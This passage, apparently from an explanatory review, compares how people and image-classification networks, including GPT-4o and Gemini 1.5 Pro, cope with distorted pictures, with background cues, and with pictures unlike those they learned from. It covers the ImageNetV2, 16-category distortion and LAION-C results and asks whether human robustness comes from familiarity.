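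People may have had an advantage in the ImageNetV2 test because they had no time limit and could consult example pictures. Shankar and colleagues separately analysed the pictures that people had typically labelled within a minute. On the ImageNetV2 pictures in this group, every person scored at least 97.5%, and the best network scored 92.3%. People's advantage therefore did not come from long study of hard pictures, although this selection also favours pictures that people find easy.

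Backgrounds are a more serious problem for the claim that networks have overtaken people. Stickers covered about 66% of the objects Li and colleagues measured at the weakest setting and 92% at the strongest, and geometric shapes covered 62% to 93%. They suspect that some networks recognised the category from visible parts of the background. This would be easy with only 16 categories, since visible water makes a boat or a fish much more likely than a chair.

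This strategy works because the pictures are ImageNet photographs with distortions that change how they look but keep the link between object and background that the networks learned in training. A network could beat people on noisy pictures of sea turtles in the sea and still fail on a clear photograph of a tortoise in the water. LAION-C therefore measures robustness to strange distortions but not to changes in spurious correlations.

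Using 16 categories also means that people don't have to learn to tell apart 118 breeds of dog, which was their main weakness in the study by Shankar and colleagues. It also hides errors between similar objects, because a network that mistakes one breed for another under heavy noise is still marked correct if it answers "dog".

General-purpose models have been tested less thoroughly. Li and colleagues gave 48,000 of their pictures to GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with instructions that described the 16 categories. GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 50.2%, both above the average person but below EVA-G. Both models date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

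### People's own experience

Xu and colleagues point out that "out-of-distribution" has no clear meaning for people, because nobody has a record of everything a person has seen, whereas the networks' training data are at least partly known. Most adults have seen drawings, fog and blurred photographs all their lives, so their success on sketches may come partly from familiarity, just as CLIP's success on renditions came largely from having renditions in its training data.

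The 2021 results only partly fit this idea. People did better than networks on sketches, silhouettes and blur, which people know well, and worse on false colours and scrambled wave patterns, which they rarely encounter. But networks also did better on low-contrast and greyscale pictures, which are familiar to most people. Tests with young children, who have had fewer years to see such pictures, could help separate familiarity from a more general ability. Trained adults lost almost no accuracy on ImageNetV2, but this does not show that an observer could handle that shift without broad experience.
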